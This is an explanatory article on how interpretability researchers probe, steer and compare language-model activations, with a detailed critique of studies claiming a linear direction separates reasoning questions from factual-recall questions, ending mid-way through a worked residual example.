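# How language models represent code, prose, reasoning and factual recall, and whether different models do it alike

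## Activations, directions and what it means to share a representation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its layers, one after another, turn the text into long lists of numbers, which are the model's internal representation of the text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Some compare the numbers for different kinds of text, such as a Python function and an English paragraph, or an arithmetic problem and a question about a capital city. They want to know whether a model represents these kinds of text separately, whether it represents the same idea the same way in each, and whether separately trained models organize their representations alike. This work requires access to a model's internals, so most of it uses models with public weights, usually with 14 billion parameters (the numbers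 that training adjusts) or fewer.

### From text to activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The five models that Yuan and Su (2026) examined in *Beyond Language* have 28 to 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 to 4,096 numbers.

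Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions, leaving out the normalization steps:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each layer adds to a token's vector without overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Many studies use only the last token's activation, because attention at that position can draw on the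 whole text.

The feed-forward part contains another, longer list of numbers, and each position in that list is a neuron. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may be active for several unrelated concepts. This is one reason researchers look at directions instead.

### Directions, and what researchers do with them

Activation space has thousands of dimensions, but it works like a flat map on which each text is a point. A direction is an arrow across the map. A text's projection onto that direction is a single number for how far along the arrow the text lies, found by drawing a perpendicular from the text's point to the arrow's line. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) writes an activation h as αd + η, where d is the direction, α is the amount of d in h, and η is the part of h at right angles to d.

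The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. The result is called a difference-of-means direction. Hong and colleagues found one by averaging a model's activations separately over questions such as "What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?" and questions such as "What is the capital city of the USA?", then taking the difference.

To fit a linear probe, a researcher freezes the model, labels a set of texts, and searches for weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe also works on new texts, then a weighted sum of the activation is enough to recover the label, though the model may not use that information. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the result depends heavily on the choice of labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026)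 describes a case from 2023 in which Nanda and colleagues fitted probes to a small model of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone or your stone", accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that a linear probe could recover the board state from the activations after all.

To find out whether a direction matters to the model's behavior, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

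h′ = h + αr

Ablation takes something away. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it, so that its projection becomes zero (r̂ is r rescaled to length one):

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

Researchers also ablate neurons or whole parts of a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls steering one of the most direct ways to test whether a feature influences the output or is only correlated with it.

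Activation patching uses two texts and needs no direction. In the method as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs the model on a "clean" input and stores its activations, then runs it on a "corrupted" input while substituting the stored activations at one layer. If the model gives the clean answer again, that layer carries something the answer depends on. The result can change considerably with the pair of texts and the way the output is scored, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats this warning for work on code. A successful patch is evidence that the layer contributes causally in one set-up, but it doesn't explain the model's algorithm.

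A probe's weights and a steering vector behave differently when a model's activations are rescaled, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Both are lists of the same length, and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. But if someone rewrites a model so that one coordinate of its activations is twice as large, the steering vector's entry for that coordinate must double to have the same effect, while the probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. Comparing the angle between the two therefore assumes a particular way of measuring angles in activation space, and using probe weights directly as a steering vector assumes a fixed scale as well.

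All these methods rest on an older idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions. Its best-known early support came in 2013 from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, so each claimed direction needs its own evidence for a given model, layer and set of texts.

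### Code against prose, reasoning against recall

The contrast between code and prose is one of form (how a text is written) rather than content (what it says). Anyone can check the label by looking at the text, so it is rarely in dispute. But code differs from prose in many ways at once. It has more brackets and indentation, a narrower vocabulary, and often different subject matter. Any of these differences that could explain a probe's success is a confound.

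The distinction between reasoning and recall is harder to define. Asked "What is 12 times 12?", a model might carry out the multiplication or retrieve 144 as a stored fact. Different models may use different methods, and the same model may switch methods during training. A benchmark label of "reasoning" records only what someone expected the question to require. Hong and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o score each question in one benchmark between 0 (memory) and 1 (reasoning), and they split the set at 0.5. The scores may well be sensible descriptions of the questions, but they don't show how Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the study, arrived at its answers.

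If a model gets 12 times 12 right but fails on comparable products that are rarer in its training data, it more likely recalled the answer than computed it. Hong and colleagues define memorization similarly, as poor generalization on reasoning problems. Other researchers use the word for verbatim reproduction of training text, or for the change in a model's predictions when a particular example is missing from its training data. A model can meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, it can recite a software license word for word and still solve new equations. A reasoning–recall direction is fitted to distinguish questions that require working out an answer from those that require recalling a fact, so it does not necessarily represent memorization in any of these senses.

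Code and prose can also each involve reasoning, recall or both. For example, writing a Python function that returns the capital of France takes recall. When Hong and colleagues plotted activations for two benchmarks of programming tasks, the points fell near the boundary between their reasoning and recall questions. They take this as a sign that programming needs both. But the points could also fall there if the direction separating those questions partly tracks some other difference between them, and the plot alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

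### How texts can separate and still share content

A probe can tell code from prose perfectly even if the model represents their content in the same way. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a form part and a content part, and that the two lie in different subspaces. (A subspace is the set of points one can reach by moving along a few chosen directions.) In a toy model whose activations have three numbers, for example, the first might depend on form and the other two on content.

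| Idea | Written as code | Written as prose |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | (5, 2, 1) | (−5, 2, 1) |
| Add up a list | (5, −1, 2) | (−5, −1, 2) |

In this model, a probe that uses the first number separates code from prose without error. The code and prose versions of each idea are identical in every other number, so they fully share the rest of their representation.

The code and prose versions of "reverse a list" are 10 units apart, while the two pieces of code are about 3.2 units apart. The part of the representation that encodes each idea is exactly the same in code and prose, but it is small. Someone who looked only at overall distance would see texts clustering by form and might conclude that the model has no common representation of the ideas. Yuan and Su report a broadly similar pattern in five real models. Form accounted for more of the geometry than content did in all five, but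 they could extract a small subspace in which the same concept looked alike across prose, code and mathematical notation.

The toy model also shows how a careless choice of texts can distort a direction. With all four texts, the code average minus the prose average is (10, 0, 0), which reflects only form. If the researcher had collected only code that reverses lists and only prose about adding them up, the difference would be (10, 3, −1). This direction still separates the two groups perfectly, but it mixes form with subject matter, and the probe's accuracy would not reveal the mixture. Matched texts, which express the same ideas in each form, help avoid this problem.

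Real activations may not split so neatly. The form and content directions may overlap, or the content part of an idea may differ somewhat between code and prose. If the picture is right, though, a probe for content fitted only on prose should also work on code, which researchers can test.

### What "the same in two models" can mean

Two independently trained models differ at least in the random numbers they started from, and often in data and design. People who say that two such models represent the same texts "in the same way" may mean any of three things.

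Two models make *the same separation* if each has a direction that distinguishes code from prose. To test this, the researcher fits a new probe for each model and never compares the two directions. The claim is weak, since both probes might succeed because code contains more brackets, even if the models differ in almost everything else.

Two models have the same geometry if a rotation, or some other linear map, carries one model's activations onto the other's. This covers the whole arrangement of the texts, and it implies that if a linear probe works in one model, a translated version of it works in the other. The claim is stronger if only rotations are allowed, because a rotation preserves every distance and angle, while a general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

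Two models can share a representation in the sense that their individual neurons or coordinates correspond, perhaps after reordering. A neuron active for code in one model then has a counterpart in the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls this strong alignment, and calls a match up to a linear map weak alignment.

Whether the claim about coordinates makes sense depends on the part of the model. In the feed-forward part, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are natural units. In the residual stream, single coordinates should in theory have no special status, but according to a 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, this expectation turned out to be wrong in practice.

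Researchers disagree about which maps should count as harmless. Raghu and colleagues (2017), as discussed in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), argued for all invertible linear maps, because the next layer could undo any such map and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, replied that training is sensitive to stretching, and that networks with different random starts tend to develop the same large directions of variation. On their view, a measure that ignores scale discards something the networks have in common. For Yao and colleagues, the answer depends on the claim and on the place in the model. One can freely change the angles and lengths of the query and key vectors that attention uses internally without altering what the model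 computes, so a similarity of angles there is a property of one set of weights. The same change does not affect the residual stream.

### RSA, CKA and CCA

If two models' activation vectors have different numbers of components, no rotation can match them directly. Three measures avoid this problem by using both models' activations on the same texts.

To compare two models with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher computes the distance between the representations of each pair of texts in each model, then correlates the two lists of distances. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2008) introduced the method in neuroscience to compare brain recordings with computer models without knowing which voxel corresponds to which unit. One of the lists can also come from a theory. For example, a researcher may set the distance to 0 for pairs of texts with the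 same content and 1 for all other pairs, then test how well a model's distances fit.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities between texts and gives a score from 0 to 1. The similarity of two texts is usually the inner product of their activations, which one gets by multiplying matching numbers and adding up. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per text and with averages subtracted, linear CKA is

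‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the first model's coordinates and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly across the texts. It then finds the most strongly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, with each new pair uncorrelated with all earlier ones. The usual score is the average of these correlations.

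The measures can give very different results, even in the toy model. Suppose a second model has the same four activations, except that the first number is a tenth as large, 0.5 for code and −0.5 for prose. A linear map converts one model's activations exactly into the other's. But in the second model the code and prose versions of an idea are only 1 unit apart, so the texts cluster by idea, while in the first model they cluster by form.

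| Measure | Changes that leave the score alone | Score for the two toy models |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distances, rank correlation) | Rotation, uniform rescaling, shift | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling, shift | 0.2 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shift | 1 |

All of these scores are correct. CCA gives a perfect match because a linear probe can recover the same information from both models, and CKA gives a poor one because the proportions have changed. What RSA ignores depends on which distance is used. A plain rotation would give a score of 1 in every row, so a high score on any of the three measures doesn't show whether individual neurons correspond. The scores also depend on the texts, since two models can look similar on one collection and different on another.

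CCA has another weakness when there are few texts. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if activations have at least as many coordinates as there are texts, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, whatever the networks have learned. Comparisons of language models usually meet this condition. Yuan and Su's benchmark, for example, has 324 texts and activations of at least 1,600 numbers, so CCA can distinguish their models only after they reduce the activations to a few dimensions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that small samples can inflate CKA too. A score therefore means little unless we know what unrelated representations would score on the same texts.

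## Linear readouts that tell reasoning questions from recall questions

The simplest thing to compare across models is a single direction in each. Hong and colleagues fitted a reasoning–recall direction in each of eight models, and two papers from 2026 build on their method.

### How Hong and colleagues extracted the direction

Hong and colleagues hypothesized that language models have a linear feature which, when active, leads them to solve problems by applying general rules. Without it, they proposed, a model stays in a "memorization mode" and does badly on variations of familiar problems. To look for the feature, they subtracted the average last-token activation for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions at each layer, which gives one direction per layer. The calculation includes no separate definition of reasoning, so the meaning of each direction depends entirely on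 which questions go into each group.

| Dataset | Contents | Group |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems | Reasoning |
| MGSM | GSM8K problems translated into ten languages | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro, score above 0.5 | Multiple-choice questions from 14 fields | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro, score of 0.5 or less | Multiple-choice questions from 14 fields | Recall |
| PopQA | Short questions about facts, such as who wrote a book | Recall |
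| C-Eval, humanities part | Chinese exam questions | Recall |

Only MMLU-Pro needed its questions sorted individually, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted them. Its instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for unit conversions, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. A question with a number and one calculation step therefore scores 0.8, well inside the reasoning group. A question without numbers needs at least two calculation steps to reach that group.

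The prompt also defined a score of zero as "Purely factual recall or the inference of humanities knowledge". One of its example answers describes a legal question, about a building owner whose neighbor claims damages for an injury, as requiring several steps of reasoning, but gives it a score of 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities. That score puts the question in the recall group. The labels therefore separate calculation from everything else at least as much as they separate reasoning from recall.

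Three of the researchers checked the scores by rating 100 questions. They agreed closely on which half each question belonged to (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.851 with GPT-4o's. But they followed the same prompt as GPT-4o, so the check is evidence that GPT-4o applied the rules as a person would, but it can't establish that the rules identify reasoning.

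Hong and colleagues repeated the extraction in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. For each, they used a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

### Turning an activation into a score

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that reasoning questions average (4, 3), and that recall questions average (0, 0). The difference of means is (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the direction rescaled to length one is (0.8, 0.6). A new question with the activation (2, 1) then has the score

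0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2

The average reasoning question scores 5 and the average recall question scores 0. If the two groups are about equally spread out, the sensible boundary is halfway between these averages, at 2.5. The new question scores just below that, so it counts as recall.

If the boundary were zero, the same question would count as reasoning, and so would roughly half of all recall questions, because their average score is zero. A raw score of zero has no special meaning. It depends on where the origin of the activation space lies, and both groups may be on one side of it. To use zero as the boundary, a researcher first has to center the activations by subtracting the midpoint, here (2, 1.5), from each one. The new question then becomes (0, −0.5) and scores −0.3, while the reasoning and recall averages score 2.5 and −2.5.

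Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, centers the scores this way, subtracting the average activation of the training questions before projecting. The study used 200 reasoning and 200 recall questions on Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with about 600 million parameters. Because the groups are the same size, the overall average is the midpoint between the two group averages, and in layer 18 the groups' average scores were 19.73 and −19.73. With three times as many reasoning questions as recall questions, the overall average would have been closer to the reasoning group, and zero would again have been off-center.

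Hong and colleagues used the raw projection and treated questions near zero as borderline. In all eight of their models, reasoning questions mostly scored above zero and recall questions mostly below, so zero lay between the groups, though not necessarily halfway. Where zero falls affects claims about which questions are borderline, but not rank correlations, because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged.

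The choice has larger consequences in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the direction to adjust rewards during reinforcement learning. The method averages the activations over a model's whole answer and projects the average onto the direction. Without subtracting a midpoint, it counts the answer as "reasoning-aligned" if the result is above zero and as "memorization-aligned" otherwise. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 40% of answers from their trained Qwen3-1.7B counted as reasoning-aligned, against 60% for Qwen3-4B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a stronger latent capacity to reason. But the two models have different activations and therefore different midpoints, so a 20-point gap could appear even if both approached the problems the same way. Xia and colleagues also fitted the direction to the last tokens of questions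 but applied it to averages over answers.

### How well the scores separate the questions

Hong and colleagues first examined the separation with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional view of a space with thousands of dimensions. In a middle layer of each of the four base models, the reasoning and recall questions formed two distinct groups. Further analysis of Llama and Mistral showed that the first direction accounted for most of the difference between the two groups' means.

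PCA ignores the labels, which is valuable here because a difference of means can look impressive on the very questions used to compute it. Take 600 vectors, each made of 4,096 independent random numbers, and divide them into two groups of 300 by coin toss. The direction between the group averages will separate those 600 vectors with more than 99% accuracy and will be useless on new ones. Hong and colleagues describe no held-out questions for the readout, but a division that also appears in the PCA plots is unlikely to be an accident of this kind. Nabi did test on held-out questions. The best difference-of-means direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, with an AUROC that rounds to 1. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen reasoning question scores higher than a randomly chosen recall question, so 0.5 is guessing.)

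Overfitting therefore doesn't explain the result, but how the two groups of questions differ is less clear. Hong and colleagues argue that the direction cannot reflect superficial wording, because it separates reasoning questions from recall questions across formats (multiple-choice or open), subjects and languages. This argument has some force. MGSM includes Chinese word problems and C-Eval is in Chinese, so a direction that only detected Chinese could not group the Chinese MGSM problems with reasoning and C-Eval with recall. But a translated word problem keeps its numerals and subject, and the direction could be detecting either.

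Hong and colleagues also compared the projections with GPT-4o's scores for MMLU-Pro questions. The Spearman correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.840 for the Llama base model and 0.752 for the Mistral base model. Their p-values correspond to about 600 questions. Projections rose gradually with the scores, and they conclude that reasoning and recall are two ends of a spectrum, with questions whose projections are near zero probably drawing on both.

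The correlations are weaker evidence for a spectrum than they appear, because the questions were grouped by GPT-4o's scores in the first place. A direction that perfectly separated two equal groups, but contained no information about the order within either, would still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 with the scores. Mistral's correlation is no higher than that, though Llama's is. The plot also has no questions that GPT-4o scored between 0.40 and 0.60, and those would best test what a projection near the boundary means.

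To compare base and instruction-tuned models, Hong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, at every layer, between each question's activation and the direction that separates reasoning from recall questions. The similarity had opposite signs for the two kinds of question, most clearly in the middle layers. The layer-by-layer curves for base and tuned models were highly consistent in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and less so in OLMo 2. Hong and colleagues suggest that models develop the feature during pretraining rather than in later tuning.

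That is plausible, since the separation is already present in the base models. But similar curves don't establish that the direction stays the same, because a direction fitted separately to each version could also produce them. Nabi found that the direction in Qwen3-0.6B turned considerably after reinforcement learning. A base model and its tuned version also aren't trained independently, since tuning starts from the base model's weights. All four families make the same separation, which is better evidence that different models agree, though only in the weak sense that each has some direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions.

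### One direction does not mean one feature

Nabi compared the difference-of-means direction with a linear probe fitted to all 1,024 numbers in each activation. The probe did no better, and Nabi takes this as evidence that the distinction is approximately one-dimensional in this model and dataset. Nabi argues that if the model encoded the distinction in several ways at once, the probe should have done better by combining them.

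A linear probe for two labels, like a difference of averages, reduces each activation to one number, w·h + b, however many coordinates go into it. With either method, several unrelated cues, such as numerals, subject and sentence structure, can all contribute to that number. In Nabi's comparison, plain subtraction found a direction as good as an optimized one, but both methods scored at the ceiling, so the probe had no room to do better. The comparison doesn't show how many features contribute to that direction.

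The two directions also differed. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.85 across the 28 layers and dropped to around 0.75 (an angle of about 40 degrees) near layer 15, even though both classified almost perfectly there. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either as that layer's only reasoning direction.

### Where programming problems fall

The programming tasks that Hong and colleagues found near the boundary came from MBPP and HumanEval, two benchmarks in neither group. MBPP consists of short Python tasks described in English, while HumanEval gives the opening of a function and a description of what it should do. The researchers plotted both alongside the two halves of MMLU-Pro, using the base versions of Llama and Mistral, and took the result as further support for a spectrum.

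This interpretation fits programming as an activity, since a programmer has to remember what a library function is called and work out what a loop will do. But a text unrelated to either group of questions can also land near the boundary.

In the two-number example, suppose that a programming task has the activation (−3, 8). Its score is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 8 = 2.4, almost exactly at the boundary of 2.5. But the task is about 8.6 units from the average reasoning question and 8.5 from the average recall question, which are only 5 units from each other. The score makes the task look halfway between the two groups because the projection discards the coordinate that shows how far it is from both. A PCA plot of real activations has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it keeps only two dimensions out of thousands.

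Hong and colleagues fitted their direction to exam questions, word problems and trivia, so it may not measure the same thing on a Python function header. One check would be to project texts that pose no problem, such as recipes or song lyrics. If they also fall near the boundary, a position there means little. A more direct test would compare programming questions with different demands. Naming the Python function that sorts a list mostly requires recall, whereas predicting what a nested loop prints takes several steps. If the direction tracks what a task demands, questions of the first kind should fall toward the recall side and questions of the second kind toward the reasoning side. Until someone runs such a test, the result is weak evidence about how models handle code.

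### Recognizing a problem and working it out

A student can often tell that an exam question requires calculus without being able to answer it. Similarly, a model's activations might encode that a question requires reasoning, whether or not the model then does any.

Subject matter is the most obvious clue to a question's type. GSM8K is all arithmetic and PopQA is all trivia, so a direction that distinguishes mathematics from general knowledge would separate them even if it didn't track reasoning. A within-subject design removes that clue by taking both groups from one field. In physics, for example, "What is the SI unit of force?" could go in the recall group and "What force accelerates 2 kg at 3 m/s²?" in the reasoning group. If a direction fitted to such questions still works on new ones, differences between subjects can't be the reason. Other differences can remain, such as the numbers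 that appear only in the reasoning question here, so a careful design would balance those as well.

MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, but GPT-4o, following its instructions, put most of the humanities on the recall side, so the split does not compare reasoning with recall within each subject. Hong and colleagues plotted the subjects separately and report that reasoning questions from different disciplines fall in the same region. Xia and colleagues came closer to a within-subject comparison by having GPT-4o score all 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, with revised instructions. Scores were low for problems that need only a standard formula or template, and high for those that need several deductions or a non-obvious construction. A direction that separates low-scoring from high-scoring problems cannot rely on the contrast between mathematics and trivia, although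 "recall" here means applying a familiar procedure rather than stating a fact.

Xia and colleagues, however, pooled the MATH problems with the datasets Hong and colleagues had used, then took the difference of means to get a direction. This direction classified reasoning and recall examples with about 93% accuracy in Qwen3-1.7B and above 84% in Qwen3-4B. Without a separate figure for MATH, the results don't show how accurate the direction is when the subject stays the same.

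The separation also doesn't depend on the model being good at the problems. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the Gemma base model answered 61.9% of GSM8K questions correctly without any intervention, and the OLMo 2 base model answered 11.5%. The PCA plots separate reasoning from recall in both models, so the direction that separates them isn't a measure of how well a model solves problems.

The direction might still mark an *attempt* to reason, successful or not. Hong and colleagues give an example that fits this idea. They asked the Llama base model how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave with speed *v*. The question was labeled recall because the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency, but the activation fell on the reasoning side. The model then did a needless calculation and answered *v*/4, so the activation's position along the direction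 matched the model's behavior better than the label did. But the question has symbols and a factor of four in it, and a direction that responded only to the appearance of a calculation problem would have put it in the same place. Hong and colleagues' steering experiments can better distinguish these explanations because they change the projection and measure the effect on the answers.

Nabi's results for the earliest layers favor the simpler explanation. In Qwen3-0.6B, the difference-of-means direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992 at the start of the network's 28 layers. The model has done very little computation by then, so it is unlikely to have worked out anything about the solution. Nabi suggests that these layers still reflect vocabulary and format, and a classifier that saw only the words of the questions did almost as well. Later layers may well add information about how the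 model will tackle a problem, but these questions are too easy to tell apart for the score to show it, since the AUROC could rise only from about 0.992 to 1.

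## Tests of whether the readouts detect wording, length or source

Nabi's direction separated reasoning questions from recall questions almost perfectly. But the two groups can also differ in length, wording and source, and a direction that detected any of these could score just as well.

### Why high accuracy proves little

If three points on a sheet of paper are not all on one line, a straight line can divide them correctly however they are labeled "reasoning" or "recall". More generally, in a space of *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can produce any labeling of *d* + 1 points in general position, which is the equivalent condition for more dimensions. A linear probe has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers, made up of *d* weights (w) and one constant (b). If h is a text's position in the space, requiring w·h + b to equal 1 for each reasoning text and −1 for each recall text gives one equation per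 text. With *d* + 1 texts, there are as many unknowns as equations, and general position guarantees a solution.

Each of Nabi's activations has 1,024 numbers, so a probe could fit any labeling of the 400 questions, and only its accuracy on held-out questions counts as evidence. Nabi split the questions into five parts and tested the probe on each part after fitting it on the other four. With shuffled labels, the probe's AUROC was 0.48, about the same as guessing.

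Held-out questions usually come from the same datasets as the training questions and share their peculiarities. If the reasoning questions are longer in the training set, they will be longer in the test set too, and a probe that measures length will pass the test, however many questions are collected from those datasets.

### Control tasks

A probe might also succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to learn them word by word. Because the same words recur in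 the test sentences, a probe that can learn thousands of these word-tag pairs will do well.

Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate at the real task, but it could learn almost any tagging, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

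Other researchers criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unlike natural language, because a word such as "love" always has the same tag in a control task but can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the trained model was replaced with a random one, which means that control accuracy does not depend only on the probe's own capacity.

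Nabi's shuffled labels resemble a control task but test less. Each question appears only once, so no probe can learn the random label of a held-out question, and the score should be near chance however powerful the probe is. A closer equivalent would give random labels to whole datasets. Nabi took the reasoning questions from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the recall questions from two trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. One could instead train a probe to separate GSM8K and PopQA from MATH-500 and TriviaQA, a grouping with no obvious meaning. If that probe also scored close to 1, it would mean a probe can learn any grouping of these datasets, and the original probe's success at separating reasoning from recall would be much less interesting.

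### Length and vocabulary

Nabi first compared MATH-500 with PopQA. A classifier given only the number of tokens in each question separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe fitted to these datasets could therefore have found a "reasoning direction" that only measured question length.

To remove this confound, Nabi first paired questions of nearly equal length, but this left only 20 questions. Nabi then added GSM8K and TriviaQA, removed duplicates, and chose the final 400 from the remaining 97,477 questions so that the two groups had similar shares of questions in each 10-token range of length.

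| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, MATH-500 against PopQA | about 96.5% | about 0.994 |
| Length only, 400 matched questions | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Word frequencies, same 400 questions | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Difference-of-means direction, same 400 questions | 99.75% | 1.000 |

Matching the questions by length removed most of the information in length. Some remained, perhaps because questions in the same range can still differ by several tokens. Matching did little to remove differences in vocabulary. The word-frequency classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to those that appear in many texts. It misclassified only 16 of the 400 questions, compared with one for the direction, even though it ignores almost all sentence structure.

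That leaves 15 questions to explain with the activations. Nabi concludes that the activations carry more information about the label than "surface lexical statistics alone". In one sense, they can't carry more than the full text does, because the model computes them from the text. They only make that information easier for a simple classifier to find.

Qwen3-0.6B's knowledge of related words could also explain the result on the 15 questions. The TF-IDF classifier trained on 320 questions in each round, and it could not use the word "kilograms" if none of them contained it. Qwen3-0.6B had learned from a vast amount of text that kilograms and pounds appear in similar sentences, so a question about one will produce activations like those for the other. A probe could then classify both correctly without any representation of reasoning. Nabi describes the direction as a separator of these particular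 groups of questions and calls the remaining difference in vocabulary a central limitation.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern with a rule that a probe counts as evidence about the model only if it beats both a classifier that always picks the most common label and one given only the text. The relevant measure is the probe's margin over the better of the two. For Nabi's questions, that margin is 3.75 percentage points, compared with almost 50 over guessing.

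Other question sets have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale from education research that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. Question length did not differ significantly between levels, but a TF-IDF classifier identified the level 73% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, probably because question writers use words like "list" and "define" for the lowest levels and "design" for the highest.

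*Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a more demanding test, using 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer. Its probes read activations from Llama 3.1 8B and classified the capabilities each query required along three axes. On the axis targeted by the misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time. Three text classifiers, one of them based on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent a sentence's meaning), were right about 62% of the time. The probes got all three axes right for 60% of the queries, compared with 36–39% for the text classifiers.

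The 17-point gap on deliberately misleading queries suggests that activations contain some information about a task's demands that simple text classifiers miss. It is better evidence of this than the 4-point gap on ordinary queries. The results don't show whether the same is true of reasoning and recall, because the labels were different.

### When the label is the dataset

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* is the title of a paper whose conclusion is stronger than its evidence. In it, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalizes from particular cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of what someone has observed. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions, 250 from each of three benchmarks:

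| Benchmark | Label | Answer options | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 (logic problems) | Deduction | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Induction | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI (choosing a hypothesis that explains two observations) | Abduction | 2 | 91.2% |

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% held-out accuracy. A probe for which benchmark the prompt came from necessarily scored 100% too, because each kind of reasoning corresponds to exactly one benchmark.

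Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and fitted new probes to the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

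An example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose there are only two benchmarks, A and B, that every question in A is labeled "deduction" and every question in B is labeled "induction", and that each activation consists of two numbers.

| Benchmark and label | Activation | Benchmark's average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deduction | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| A, deduction | (5, 3) | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |
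| B, induction | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| B, induction | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |

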